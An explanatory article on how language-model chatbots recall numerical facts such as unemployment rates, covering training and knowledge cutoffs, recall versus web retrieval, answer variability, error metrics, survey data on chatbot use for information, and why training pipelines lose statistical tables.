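# Asking chatbots for facts: how reliable is a language model's memory for numbers?

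## What happens when someone asks a chatbot for a fact?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. Each uses a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a huge body of text which words are likely to come next. Many people now ask chatbots for facts that they could find with a search engine or in an official table.

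When someone asks a chatbot for a number, such as an unemployment rate or the population of a county, it can take the number from a document it fetches, or produce it from what the model retained from training, without consulting a document. Economists, climate scientists and computer scientists have begun to test how reliable these remembered numbers are.

### How the model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole word or only a piece of one. In an example from Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "Chuck" is a single token, but the rarer name "Mangione" splits into "Mang" and "ione", and "flugelhorn" splits into four tokens. An English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*. This is a rule of thumb, because developers cut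 text differently. A million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words in Anthropic's current scheme, described in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and 750,000 in its older one.

Training starts from a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. The model receives a stretch of this text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that really came next more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. The model picks up facts through this process, without anyone entering them into a table. If many training sentences give the boiling point of water, for example, weights that make "100" probable after "water boils at" predict the text better. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes what the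 weights hold as a "lossy, biased compression of the training data".

A model at this stage only continues text, and it might well continue a question with more questions. So developers train it further, on examples of instructions paired with good responses and on people's judgments of which answers are better. Anthropic (2026) says it first trained its recent models on a mix that includes publicly available internet text, then used "substantial post-training" to turn them into effective assistants. Lin points out that this later training changes the same weights that encode the facts, rather than adding a separate layer. The developer then freezes the weights, so ordinary conversations with users don't change them.

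Because the model's weights are frozen, its knowledge has an end date, called the knowledge cutoff, after which the training text contains little or nothing. Developers may give more than one cutoff date for the same model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, Anthropic lists February 2025 as the "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training text.

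Researchers can also measure a model's cutoff from outside, by testing what it knows. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The models had to answer without consulting any document or tool. Each question had four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37.0% on facts from January 2025 to 27.2% on facts from February, which is where Anthropic puts the reliable cutoff. The newer Haiku 5.5 declined much more slowly. Its accuracy began to slip on facts from October 2025 and reached its low level only in June 2026, the official cutoff. Haiku 5.5 was therefore already less accurate on facts from early 2026, even though they fell within its official range.

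Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, found a similar slope in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff was April 2024. For most of the economic statistics they asked about, the model's errors roughly doubled over the year before the cutoff. They suggest that text about recent months is scarcer because press releases appear at once, while books and academic papers take months or years. When they asked about quarters as late as 2027, the model still gave figures, and its written reasoning showed that it had switched to forecasting.

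Asking the chatbot for its own cutoff doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its cutoff as September 2022, about a year and a half too early.

### One question, two routes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What was US unemployment in the third quarter of 1994?" The official answer was 6.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (1994), published on 7 October of that year. The report gave monthly rates of 6.1% in July and August and 5.9% in September.

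On the first route, the model takes in the question as tokens and generates an answer from its weights alone, one token at a time. This is parametric recall, or recall for short. The training text very probably included news stories about unemployment in 1994, and perhaps the bureau's own tables, but the model has no copy to consult. If it outputs "6.0", that is because training made those tokens probable after that question. *PatchLens* (2026), a study that adapts research tools for non-experts, includes a quiz question about what a model did when a chatbot without search got an answer right. The correct option is that the model wrote something based on learned patterns, which matched the truth although "nothing was looked up".

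The other route is retrieval, in which the product around the model fetches a document or a database entry when the user asks the question. The model first outputs a search request, which the surrounding software carries out. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the system typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to a search provider, and may send more specific ones after the first results come back. The software adds the text of the results to the model's input alongside the user's question, and the model generates its answer from both. The user may still get a wrong figure, because the search can turn up the wrong page or the model can misread the right one.

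Recalled and retrieved answers look much the same to the user, because the same model writes both, in equally fluent prose and to the same number of decimal places. Retrieved answers often come with a link or a Sources button, but OpenAI says only that answers from a search "may include citations". A recalled answer can also mention the Bureau of Labor Statistics when the model hasn't opened its website, because text about US unemployment often mentions the bureau. A clickable link to the bureau's table is much better evidence of retrieval than the bureau's name alone.

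The user usually doesn't choose whether the chatbot searches, either. According to OpenAI's help page, users can start a search manually, but otherwise ChatGPT "may" search when a question would benefit from current information. A question about 1994 doesn't obviously qualify. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested when commercial models with access to search choose to use it. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, two models from 2025, searched on 90–92% of questions about news from after their training, but on only 2 of 200 questions about widely known facts. The wording of a question seemed to be part of the trigger, since the two models did worse on recent-news questions that lacked a cue such as a year or the word "recent". The 1994 question falls between these two groups because it is old but fairly obscure, and the study doesn't show whether a chatbot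 would search for the answer.

The developer's standing instructions to the model may also affect the choice, and users can't always read them. The software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about its instructions, and according to the reply, the guidelines for web search are in a part that Anthropic has not published. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model's account of its own instructions can be wrong.

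### Why the same question can get different answers

Someone who asks the unemployment question twice may get two different figures, even if the model recalls the answer both times. This can happen because the model outputs probabilities, and in the last step of generation the software has to choose text based on them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the answer so far reads "The unemployment rate was 6." and the model gives the token "0" a probability of 60%, "1" a probability of 25%, and other digits the rest. In normal use, the software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Over many repetitions, about 60% of answers would read 6.0% and about 25% would read 6.1%. Each user sees only one answer, with no indication that the model also gave the alternatives a substantial chance.

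Early differences between answers can also grow, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. An answer that opens by discussing the recovery from the 1990–91 recession may give a different figure from one that opens with the monthly rates. Some models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI notes that those tokens may not appear in the answer the user sees.

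A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. In a simple model, a temperature of zero makes the output essentially the same every time, but large commercial models are less consistent. When Crane and colleagues repeatedly sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet identical questions about US economic growth, only 42% of response pairs matched in their first 50 characters at a temperature of zero, compared with 22% at the default setting of one. The growth estimates varied almost equally at both settings, with a typical spread of about 0.8 percentage points around the average for a given quarter.

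### Three kinds of number

The boiling point of water at sea level is the same in every textbook and every year, so a great many training sentences give that value, and a test needs only one correct answer.

Other numbers differ by place or by firm. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, each with its own population, and knowing one doesn't help much in estimating another. Temperatures also vary by place. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average July temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land. Each point has one reference value, but a model has to distinguish thousands of them, and many of the places are rarely written about.

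The third kind is a time series, which is the values of one quantity at successive dates. Quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, is the standard example. The model has to attach each value to the right date, and neighboring values look very similar. The value for a given date can also change after publication, because statistical agencies publish an early figure and then revise it as more data arrive or their methods improve. Each published version is called a vintage. The earliest is the first print, and the later ones are revisions. The question "What was GDP growth in the third quarter of 1994?" can therefore have several answers, each correct for some vintage, so a fair test has to specify the vintage.

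Unemployment figures for 1994 were also revised, but only slightly. The first published average for the third quarter was 7.914 million unemployed people. That December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Earnings* (1994) announced the usual annual revision of the seasonally adjusted figures, which exclude regular calendar patterns such as holiday hiring. Ten years later, the monthly counts in the Bureau's *U.S. Labor Force Statistics* averaged 7.871 million. August's unemployment rate had changed from 6.1% to 6.0%, but the quarter still averaged 6.0%. A chatbot that answers "6.0%" is therefore right under both versions of the data, while one that gives the number of unemployed people could be right under one and slightly wrong under the other.

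A single release can also contain similar figures that are easy to confuse. The rate for September 1994 was 5.9% with seasonal adjustment and 5.6% without it. The bureau had also redesigned its survey that January, and it warned that the 1994 figures were not directly comparable with those for 1993. A model trained on text that mixes these figures, often without labeling them, has many opportunities to produce a real statistic that answers a different question.

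### How to score a wrong number

Researchers measure error in several ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same answers. Suppose a chatbot answers the unemployment question three times, with 6.0%, 6.5% and 5.8%. These answers are invented, but the two wrong ones are real rates for other months of 1994. In the later vintage, the rate was 6.5% in March and 5.8% in October.

| Answer | Error (answer minus 6.0) | Squared error | Within 0.1 points? | Within 10%? |
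|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 0.0 | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 6.5% | +0.5 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| 5.8% | −0.2 | 0.04 | No | Yes |

Bias is the average error with its sign kept. Here it is (0.0 + 0.5 − 0.2) / 3 = +0.1 percentage points, so the answers are slightly too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model can have almost no bias and still be wrong every time. The sign depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between papers. Kuznetsov and colleagues subtract the true value from the model's answer, as in the table. Crane and colleagues do the reverse, so a negative figure in their results means the model overestimated.

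Root-mean-square error, or RMSE, measures the typical size of an error regardless of direction. It is the square root of the average squared error, which here is √((0.00 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 3) ≈ 0.31 points. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the answer of 6.5% accounts for most of the sum of the squares, although its error is only two and a half times that of 5.8%.

The third measure counts the answers that fall within a tolerance, so a success rate means little without knowing the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the chatbot scores one out of three. With a tolerance of 10% of the true value, which is 0.6 points here, it scores three out of three. Li and colleagues use a similar rule for company earnings per share, accepting an error of up to 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever is larger. That may be reasonable for earnings, which vary enormously between companies,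 but it would accept an unemployment rate from the wrong season.

Both Crane and colleagues and Kuznetsov and colleagues asked each question ten times and scored the mean of the answers, which is a sensible way to find out what the weights contain. But someone who asks a chatbot once gets a single answer, and should expect a somewhat larger error than the published ones. The error of an average can never exceed the RMSE of the answers that went into it, and it is usually smaller. For example, the mean of the three answers above is 6.1%, which is 0.1 points off, while the RMSE of the separate answers is 0.31.

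## How many people ask chatbots for facts, and why?

About half of US adults use a chatbot, and most of them use it to look things up. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 49% said they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Of these users, 86%, or 42% of all adults, said they used chatbots "to search for information", the most common of the purposes Pew listed. Smaller shares of adults get medical advice (20%) or news (13%) from a chatbot.

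However, "ever" includes people who ask a chatbot two questions a year as well as the roughly one in four adults who use one every day.

Pew's figure for August 2024 was 33%, but it isn't strictly comparable with the newer one. In the older survey, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had "ever used" one (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would answer yes to the old question and no to the new one. The new wording should therefore produce a lower figure, if anything, so the growth is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

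Many people also get AI answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines now put an AI-written summary above the links. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. In an earlier poll, conducted in July 2025 by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), 60% of adults said they used AI to find information at least some of the time, as Florida Politics reported. That is higher than Pew's 42%, perhaps because "AI" is a broader term than "chatbot" and some respondents probably had search summaries in mind.

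Estimates of how many people use chatbots for health can vary a lot with the wording of the question, even within one organization. Pew's February survey asked about medical advice in a single item, which gave the 20% above. Its August 2026 report on health counted anyone who used a chatbot for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and the share was 34%.

### Use outside the United States

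The best evidence on fact-finding in other countries is the *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people for it in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. On average, 24% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% a year earlier. Asking about the past week is a stricter test than asking whether people have ever used it this way.

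The survey also split "getting information" into separate tasks, which Pew didn't do. In mid-2025, across the six countries, 15% of respondents recalled using an AI system to research a topic in the past week, 11% to ask for advice and 11% to ask a factual question. The share asking factual questions had risen from 6% in 2024, and given that growth it is very likely higher now. The survey used online panels, which tend to over-represent educated people. Use also varied by age, with 59% of those aged 18–24 having used generative AI for any purpose in the past week, against 20% of those aged 55 and over.

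News is still a small part of what people ask chatbots about. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% globally, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

A minority of US adults also use chatbots for political information. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, while 24% said they used them to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone.

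### Looking up a fact, or asking for something else?

Surveys can't show how much of this is strictly fact lookup, because respondents decide for themselves whether "information" includes a population figure, a recipe or an opinion on a rash. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) instead used an automated system to sort a representative sample of real ChatGPT conversations by topic. The study covers the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Three topics made up nearly 80% of conversations: practical guidance, seeking information and writing.

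A United Nations University summary of the study lists practical guidance, which includes tutoring, workout plans and hobby ideas, as the largest topic, at around 29%. Writing fell from 36% to about 24%, while seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. The distinction matters for accuracy because a factual question, such as the population of a county, has a correct answer, and the person asking can't tell from the chatbot's reply alone whether it matches. A workout plan or cover letter has no single correct answer, so the person who asked for it can judge it by reading it.

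Seeking information is the topic closest to fact lookup. It includes searches about people, current events, products and recipes, and is "a very close substitute for web search", according to the study's description, quoted in National Review. Excluding products and recipes leaves a narrower category called "specific info". *How2Everything* (2026) reproduces the study's detailed breakdown, in which specific info accounted for 18.3% of conversations. It was the most common fine-grained category, ahead of editing a text the user supplies (10.6%), tutoring (10.2%) and how-to advice (8.5%).

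Even 18.3% is an uncertain measure of how often people rely on a chatbot for facts. The category includes many requests for specific information that have nothing to do with figures or dates, and it misses facts that appear in answers to other requests. A user who asks for a draft report on the housing market may get a dozen statistics without asking for any of them individually, and the classifier would count that conversation as writing. The classification also has no separate category for requests for figures such as an unemployment rate or a company's earnings, so we don't know how many people ask chatbots for them.

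OpenAI also sorts messages by what the user wants from the exchange. In its summary of the 2025 study, it classes 49% of messages as "asking". That figure is far too high to use as the share of fact lookups, because it includes requests for advice and clarification.

Newer data suggest that looking things up has remained one of the main uses. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 1 billion and still lists information-seeking among the leading uses, with practical guidance and writing. The title refers mainly to a difference between work and the rest of life, not to a move away from questions over time. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it, and outside work "asking" is still the largest category. The data come only from personal accounts, so they would not include an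 analyst who looks up market figures through an employer's account. According to the notes to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), this probably under-represents business and technical use.

Outside researchers can't re-analyze OpenAI's logs, so a second source is useful. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (the same title as the OpenAI study), paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They collected 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Over three years, the share of conversations that sought information declined only modestly, and the share that delegated a task didn't grow. Conversations in which users expressed feelings or views were rare at first, but by the end they made up at least about 20% of the total in all four countries.

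The modest decline doesn't contradict the rise from 14% to 24% in OpenAI's data, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's is the share of conversations on a certain range of topics, while the decline concerns users' intent to seek information, whatever the topic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited the donors through Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-work, and two-thirds were men, so the results don't represent the four countries as a whole. They do show that asking for information is common outside the rich countries where most surveys take place. The researchers note that "seeking information" covers requests as different as interpreting symptoms, celebrity trivia and points of law. When they derived topics from each country's data, current affairs stood out in Nigeria, and health in India and Brazil.

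### Why not go to the source?

Economic statistics can be surprisingly hard to get from the source. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a presentation at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the example of a user who wants growth and inflation indicators for the G7, a group of seven large, rich economies. One slide shows 20 places this user could look, including two IMF databases, the World Bank, the OECD, national statistical offices such as Istat in Italy and INSEE in France, and commercial providers such as Bloomberg and Statista.

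Suppose the user picks one. The next slide shows 11 similar-sounding series, including gross domestic product and gross domestic income, the GDP price index and the GDP price deflator, and two versions of the consumer price index, one of them "chained". Some differ in ways that matter. Gross domestic income measures the same economy as GDP by adding up what people and firms earn, and the two totals rarely agree exactly. The chained consumer price index allows for shoppers switching to cheaper goods when prices change, so it usually shows slightly lower inflation than the ordinary one. The user must also choose between seasonally adjusted and unadjusted figures, and between vintages.

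A chatbot spares the user all of this. The user types the question in everyday words and gets a sentence with a number in it. This is convenient partly because the user never sees the choice between series, but that choice affects the number. Any figure for "inflation" still has to belong to one series, and if the answer doesn't name it, the user can't tell which.

Nobody seems to have asked users of official statistics why they turn to chatbots, so the evidence on motives comes from related subjects, such as health and news. Speed is a common reason in both. In Pew's health report, 28% of US adults said getting health information quickly was a motivation for using chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that among people who use chatbots for news, 42% wanted more depth or explanation, 39% said chatbots were faster than other ways of getting news, 35% valued being able to get an answer to any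 question, and 24% said a chatbot was the first place they went for most things.

Language is another reason. Of those news users, 33% used chatbots to translate news into their preferred language. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English. For many of them, a chatbot may be the easiest way to ask about a statistic documented in English.

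In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, people also explained in their own words why they trusted AI answers in search results. Many mentioned speed and convenience, and one said the answer was "usually close to what I'm looking for". The report connects such comments to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for something good enough instead of searching for the best. This is a sensible way to get the gist of a topic, but it works less well for numbers, because an answer can be close and still be the figure for a different quarter. Other respondents reasoned that AI must know a great deal because it has taken in so many textbooks, websites and scientific papers, which is a fairly natural belief about its recall.

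### Trust and use

People use chatbots for information more readily than they say they trust them. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 29% said they trusted ChatGPT, the most trusted of the AI systems included. About 17% distrusted it, and the rest had no firm view or hadn't heard of it. In every country but Argentina, fewer people trusted ChatGPT than trusted the news.

Among people who had seen AI answers in search engines, 50% said they trusted them, compared with 29% for ChatGPT. The 29% includes people who have never used ChatGPT, while the 50% leaves out everyone who hadn't noticed an AI answer, so the gap doesn't show that a search engine's name makes the same technology more credible. In the 2026 report, only 20% of the public trusted news from chatbots, but the share was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. Use may build trust, or people who already trust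 chatbots may be more likely to try them, and it isn't possible to tell which from a single survey.

Doubts about accuracy keep some people from using chatbots. In Pew's survey, 45% of non-users gave distrust of the information as a major reason, though more cited lack of interest (60%) or privacy (54%). *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026), YouGov's summary of its 2026 survey of 2,000 US adults, describes trust as the biggest barrier to wider adoption.

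People who use chatbots despite doubting them often use them for some tasks but not others. Fortune (2024) interviewed Jim Duggan, a businessman in Alabama who had ChatGPT draft marketing emails almost daily but would never have asked it about the presidential election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," Duggan said. In the AP-NORC poll the article reported on, about two-thirds of US adults had little or no confidence that AI tools provide reliable, factual information. In another AP-NORC poll less than a year later, 60% said they used AI to find information at least sometimes.

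Many people say they check chatbots' answers, particularly on health and politics. But in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults in July and August, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason. Based on focus groups with ten health professionals and ten members of the public, it concluded that chatbot answers lack the author, affiliation and citations that readers normally use to judge a source, while their formal style can sound authoritative. Tebrake's "biggest fear" for official statistics is that people will ignore the disclaimers on chatbots "because it is so easy, and the results look plausible". Even people who say they are careful may not notice when a plausible number is wrong.

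Survey answers about clicking on links are only partly reassuring. Among people who had seen AI answers in search results in 2025, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Those who trusted the answers clicked more often than those who distrusted them (46% against 20%), which suggests that many clicked to read further, not to check. Chatbot users may be somewhat warier, since in the 2026 report those who clicked through to news sources were more likely than search-engine users to say they wanted to verify the story. But they can only check this way if there is a link. When a chatbot recalls a figure without searching, a user who wants to verify it has to go back to Tebrake's 20 sources and work out which series the number was supposed to come from.

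## Why was training on web text expected to give accurate recall?

Some people in the Reuters Institute's survey trusted AI answers because the systems had been trained on so many textbooks and websites. Researchers have held a more careful version of this belief. The web contains an enormous number of facts, many of them in several places. Developers train models on much of the web, and facts help a model predict that text, so training should store them in the model's weights. A larger model has more weights and should retain more facts. If this is right, a big enough model should have stored a statistic that has been on a public website for decades, and a suitable question should retrieve it.

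Parts of this argument have held up well. It has most trouble with numbers, which was already visible in the first well-known test.

### Language models as knowledge bases

A knowledge base is a database of facts, each stored as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Dante", "born in", "Florence". Building one from text takes a series of programs, each of which adds errors. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed querying a language model instead. They turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted how often a model's top-ranked word was correct. The best model they tested was BERT-large, which Google had trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. It had 340 million parameters (or weights), which is tiny by today's standards.

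BERT-large got 32.3% of about 34,000 facts right. A conventional extraction system scored 33.8%, although the researchers had given it sentences that contained the facts. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", where each subject has one object that no other subject shares, BERT-large reached 74.5%. These results were surprisingly good for a model that nobody had trained to answer questions, and Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases".

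The same test included 1,825 dates of birth, and BERT-large got 1.4% of them right. Giving the most common answer every time would have scored 1.9%. The dates came from Wikipedia, so the model had very probably trained on the sentences that stated them.

BERT did better on places of birth (16.1%), perhaps because they are easier to guess. For Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, its top five answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. An Italian name narrows down the city much more than the year. Later studies, reviewed in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), found that BERT could guess some answers from surface cues, and that its accuracy fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements or a "not" to the sentence. So the 32.3% probably overstates how many facts the model had stored.

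Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested models on real questions instead of missing words. They called the task closed-book question answering, after exams that students take without notes. They further trained four sizes of Google's T5 model to answer questions without any documents. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for the smallest model (220 million parameters) to 50.1% for the largest (11 billion). Extra training at filling in names and dates deleted from Wikipedia sentences raised the largest model's score to 60.5%. That model's results were competitive with those of systems of the time that looked up documents.

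This was good evidence that larger models retain more, at least for trivia. But Roberts and colleagues also warned that T5 produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure. In 2021, *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* reported that BART, a similar model, had trouble memorizing details and using the ones it had memorized to answer questions.

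### Is there enough room in the weights?

Language models may recall numbers poorly because there are too many of them to store. Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, two bits distinguish four, and each further bit doubles the count. Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, since nine bits distinguish 512 possibilities.

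To measure how much a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with random birth dates, universities and employers. Apart from the city of work, which followed from the employer, the details were unrelated, so a model could only get them right by storing them. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it came up 100 times. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, based on a rough estimate from a count of about 20.5 billion words.

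Experiments with other set-ups give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained small models on random strings of tokens and found a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found a ceiling of about 0.78 bits per parameter.

Suppose a developer wanted a model to memorize the daily temperature at 10,000 weather stations over 50 years. Ignoring leap days, that is 10,000 × 365 × 50 = 182.5 million values. Each value can be stored in eight bits, which can represent 256 temperatures from −64°C to 63.5°C in half-degree steps, so the whole archive takes 1.46 billion bits.

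| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | about 410 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 repetitions | 2 | 730 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 repetitions | 1 | 1.46 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | about 1.9 billion |

Even the last of these is only about 0.2% of a model with a trillion parameters. Eight bits per value is also more than needed, since the season and neighboring stations already narrow down each temperature. So limited capacity alone doesn't explain why a large model gets a temperature wrong.

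Capacity does limit how many facts a model can store, however. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's Data Commons, a collection of public statistics, held more than 250 billion data points in September 2024. If each took 8 bits and a model stored 2 bits per parameter, they would fill a trillion-parameter model. The training text is larger still. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly a two-thousandth of that. Text compresses well, but not nearly that much, so the model can't keep most of the detail.

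Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) also argue on theoretical grounds, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that a finite model must make errors somewhere in an unlimited domain, particularly on arbitrary facts such as dates and numerical constants. This is true, but we can't use it to predict which facts a given model will lose, and a table of 182.5 million temperatures is well within the limit.

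The more serious problem with the capacity argument is how much training those storage rates require. Showing a model each temperature 1,000 times, at perhaps 20 tokens each time, would take 3.65 trillion tokens of text about the weather, about a quarter of the 15 trillion in the example above. The rates also come from training on clean text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the model's capacity for facts repeated 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Labeling the useful text, much as a web address would, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Real training text contains plenty of junk, and it may not include the temperature a user asks for.

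### How many numbers reach the training text?

Public training sets usually start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that software collects largely by following links. Many official statistics are in databases behind query forms, and the website produces a page with the numbers only after the user picks a series, a place and a range of dates. A crawler that follows links generally doesn't reach that page.

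Extracting text only from web pages also leaves out spreadsheets, which hold many of the web's tables. *TUTA* (2020), which introduced a model for reading tables, crawled about 13.5 million public spreadsheet files from more than 1.75 million websites and found about 115 million tables in them. *TabLib* (2023) describes a collection of 233 million tables from Common Crawl's web pages. The two counts come from different crawls, so they are only roughly comparable.

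Tables on ordinary web pages can disappear too. Developers use a program called an extractor to turn a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay it out, into plain text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three extractors used to build large public training sets. JusText selects for full English sentences and generally drops tables altogether. Trafilatura is designed to keep tables but can lose the contents of the cells, and resiliparse keeps the text but sometimes runs columns together. Models trained partly on table-rich pages scored 11.9% on a test of questions about tables when the text came from resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. The test measures how well a model reads a table it is given, not how well it recalls one, but a model can't learn a figure from a table that the extractor has deleted.

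Extracting text from a web page can also preserve a number but lose its meaning. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) note in *AICC* that standard extractors often flatten complex tables into unstructured text. The US unemployment rate for September 1994 was 5.9% seasonally adjusted and 5.6% unadjusted, and in a table only the headings distinguish the two figures. After flattening, the figures may follow each other, some distance from either heading.

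Developers then filter the extracted text. T5, the model that Roberts and colleagues tested, was trained on a public collection called C4. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), cleaning removed about 89% of C4's tokens, reducing it from 1.4 trillion tokens on 1.1 billion pages to 156 billion tokens on 365 million pages. Filtering makes sense because much of the web is menus, spam and placeholder text, but which pages survive depends partly on the choice of extractor. When Li and colleagues put the output of their three extractors through identical filters, only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one extractor.

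Developers also remove near-duplicate pages, which could be a particular problem for statistics. A statistical agency's monthly releases often repeat the same wording with different numbers, so a program that looks for overlapping text may treat one release as a copy of another and delete it.

All this evidence comes from public training sets. The companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish theirs, and they may well use better extractors or add statistical databases directly. Numbers also reach the training text in prose. A national unemployment rate appears in hundreds of news stories, which survive extraction and filtering quite easily. The rate for a single county in the same month may appear only in a table or behind a web form.

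### What training rewards

Even when the right figure appears in the training text, training only raises the probability of that figure after the words that precede it. No step compares the figure with the official source. If 70 sentences about September 1994 give the unemployment rate as 5.9% and 30 give it as 5.6%, the best possible prediction assigns them probabilities of about 70% and 30%. This is true whether the 30 sentences reported the unadjusted rate or repeated a typing error.

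Training also does little to make a model memorize a figure that appears rarely. If a model has learned only that the unemployment rate is one of 32 plausible values, storing the exact value would improve its prediction by five bits each time the figure came up. If the figure comes up once in 15 trillion tokens, the total gain is only five bits, while a slightly better model of English grammar gains a little in almost every sentence and is therefore a far better use of the weights. Roberts and colleagues write that this kind of training "provides no guarantees as to whether a model will learn a fact or not".

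Morris and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained models on real text. As the amount of text grew past what a model could hold, the model stored less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns. This is useful for most purposes, because general patterns let a model write new sentences. For a temperature archive, the pattern is that July in Arizona is hot. A model that has learned only this will give a believable temperature for Phoenix on a particular July day, but the figure will usually be wrong by at least a few degrees.

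### What is left of the assumption

Later evidence supports the claim that larger models retain more. Li asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to the very obscure. Among 93 models whose size is public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, at least up to June 2026. Although small models have improved quickly at reasoning, they apparently haven't improved at remembering facts.

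Models also often recall much-repeated facts well. In Li's results, strong models answer nearly all the questions in the two easiest groups correctly. On the hardest group, the best models get only about 22–28% right, and some of those answers are lucky guesses. Li sorted the questions partly by which models could answer them, so the sorting itself produces some of this contrast. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5, a leading model of early 2026 that scored 82.6% overall, still missed most of the hardest questions, many of which ask only for the year an institution was founded.

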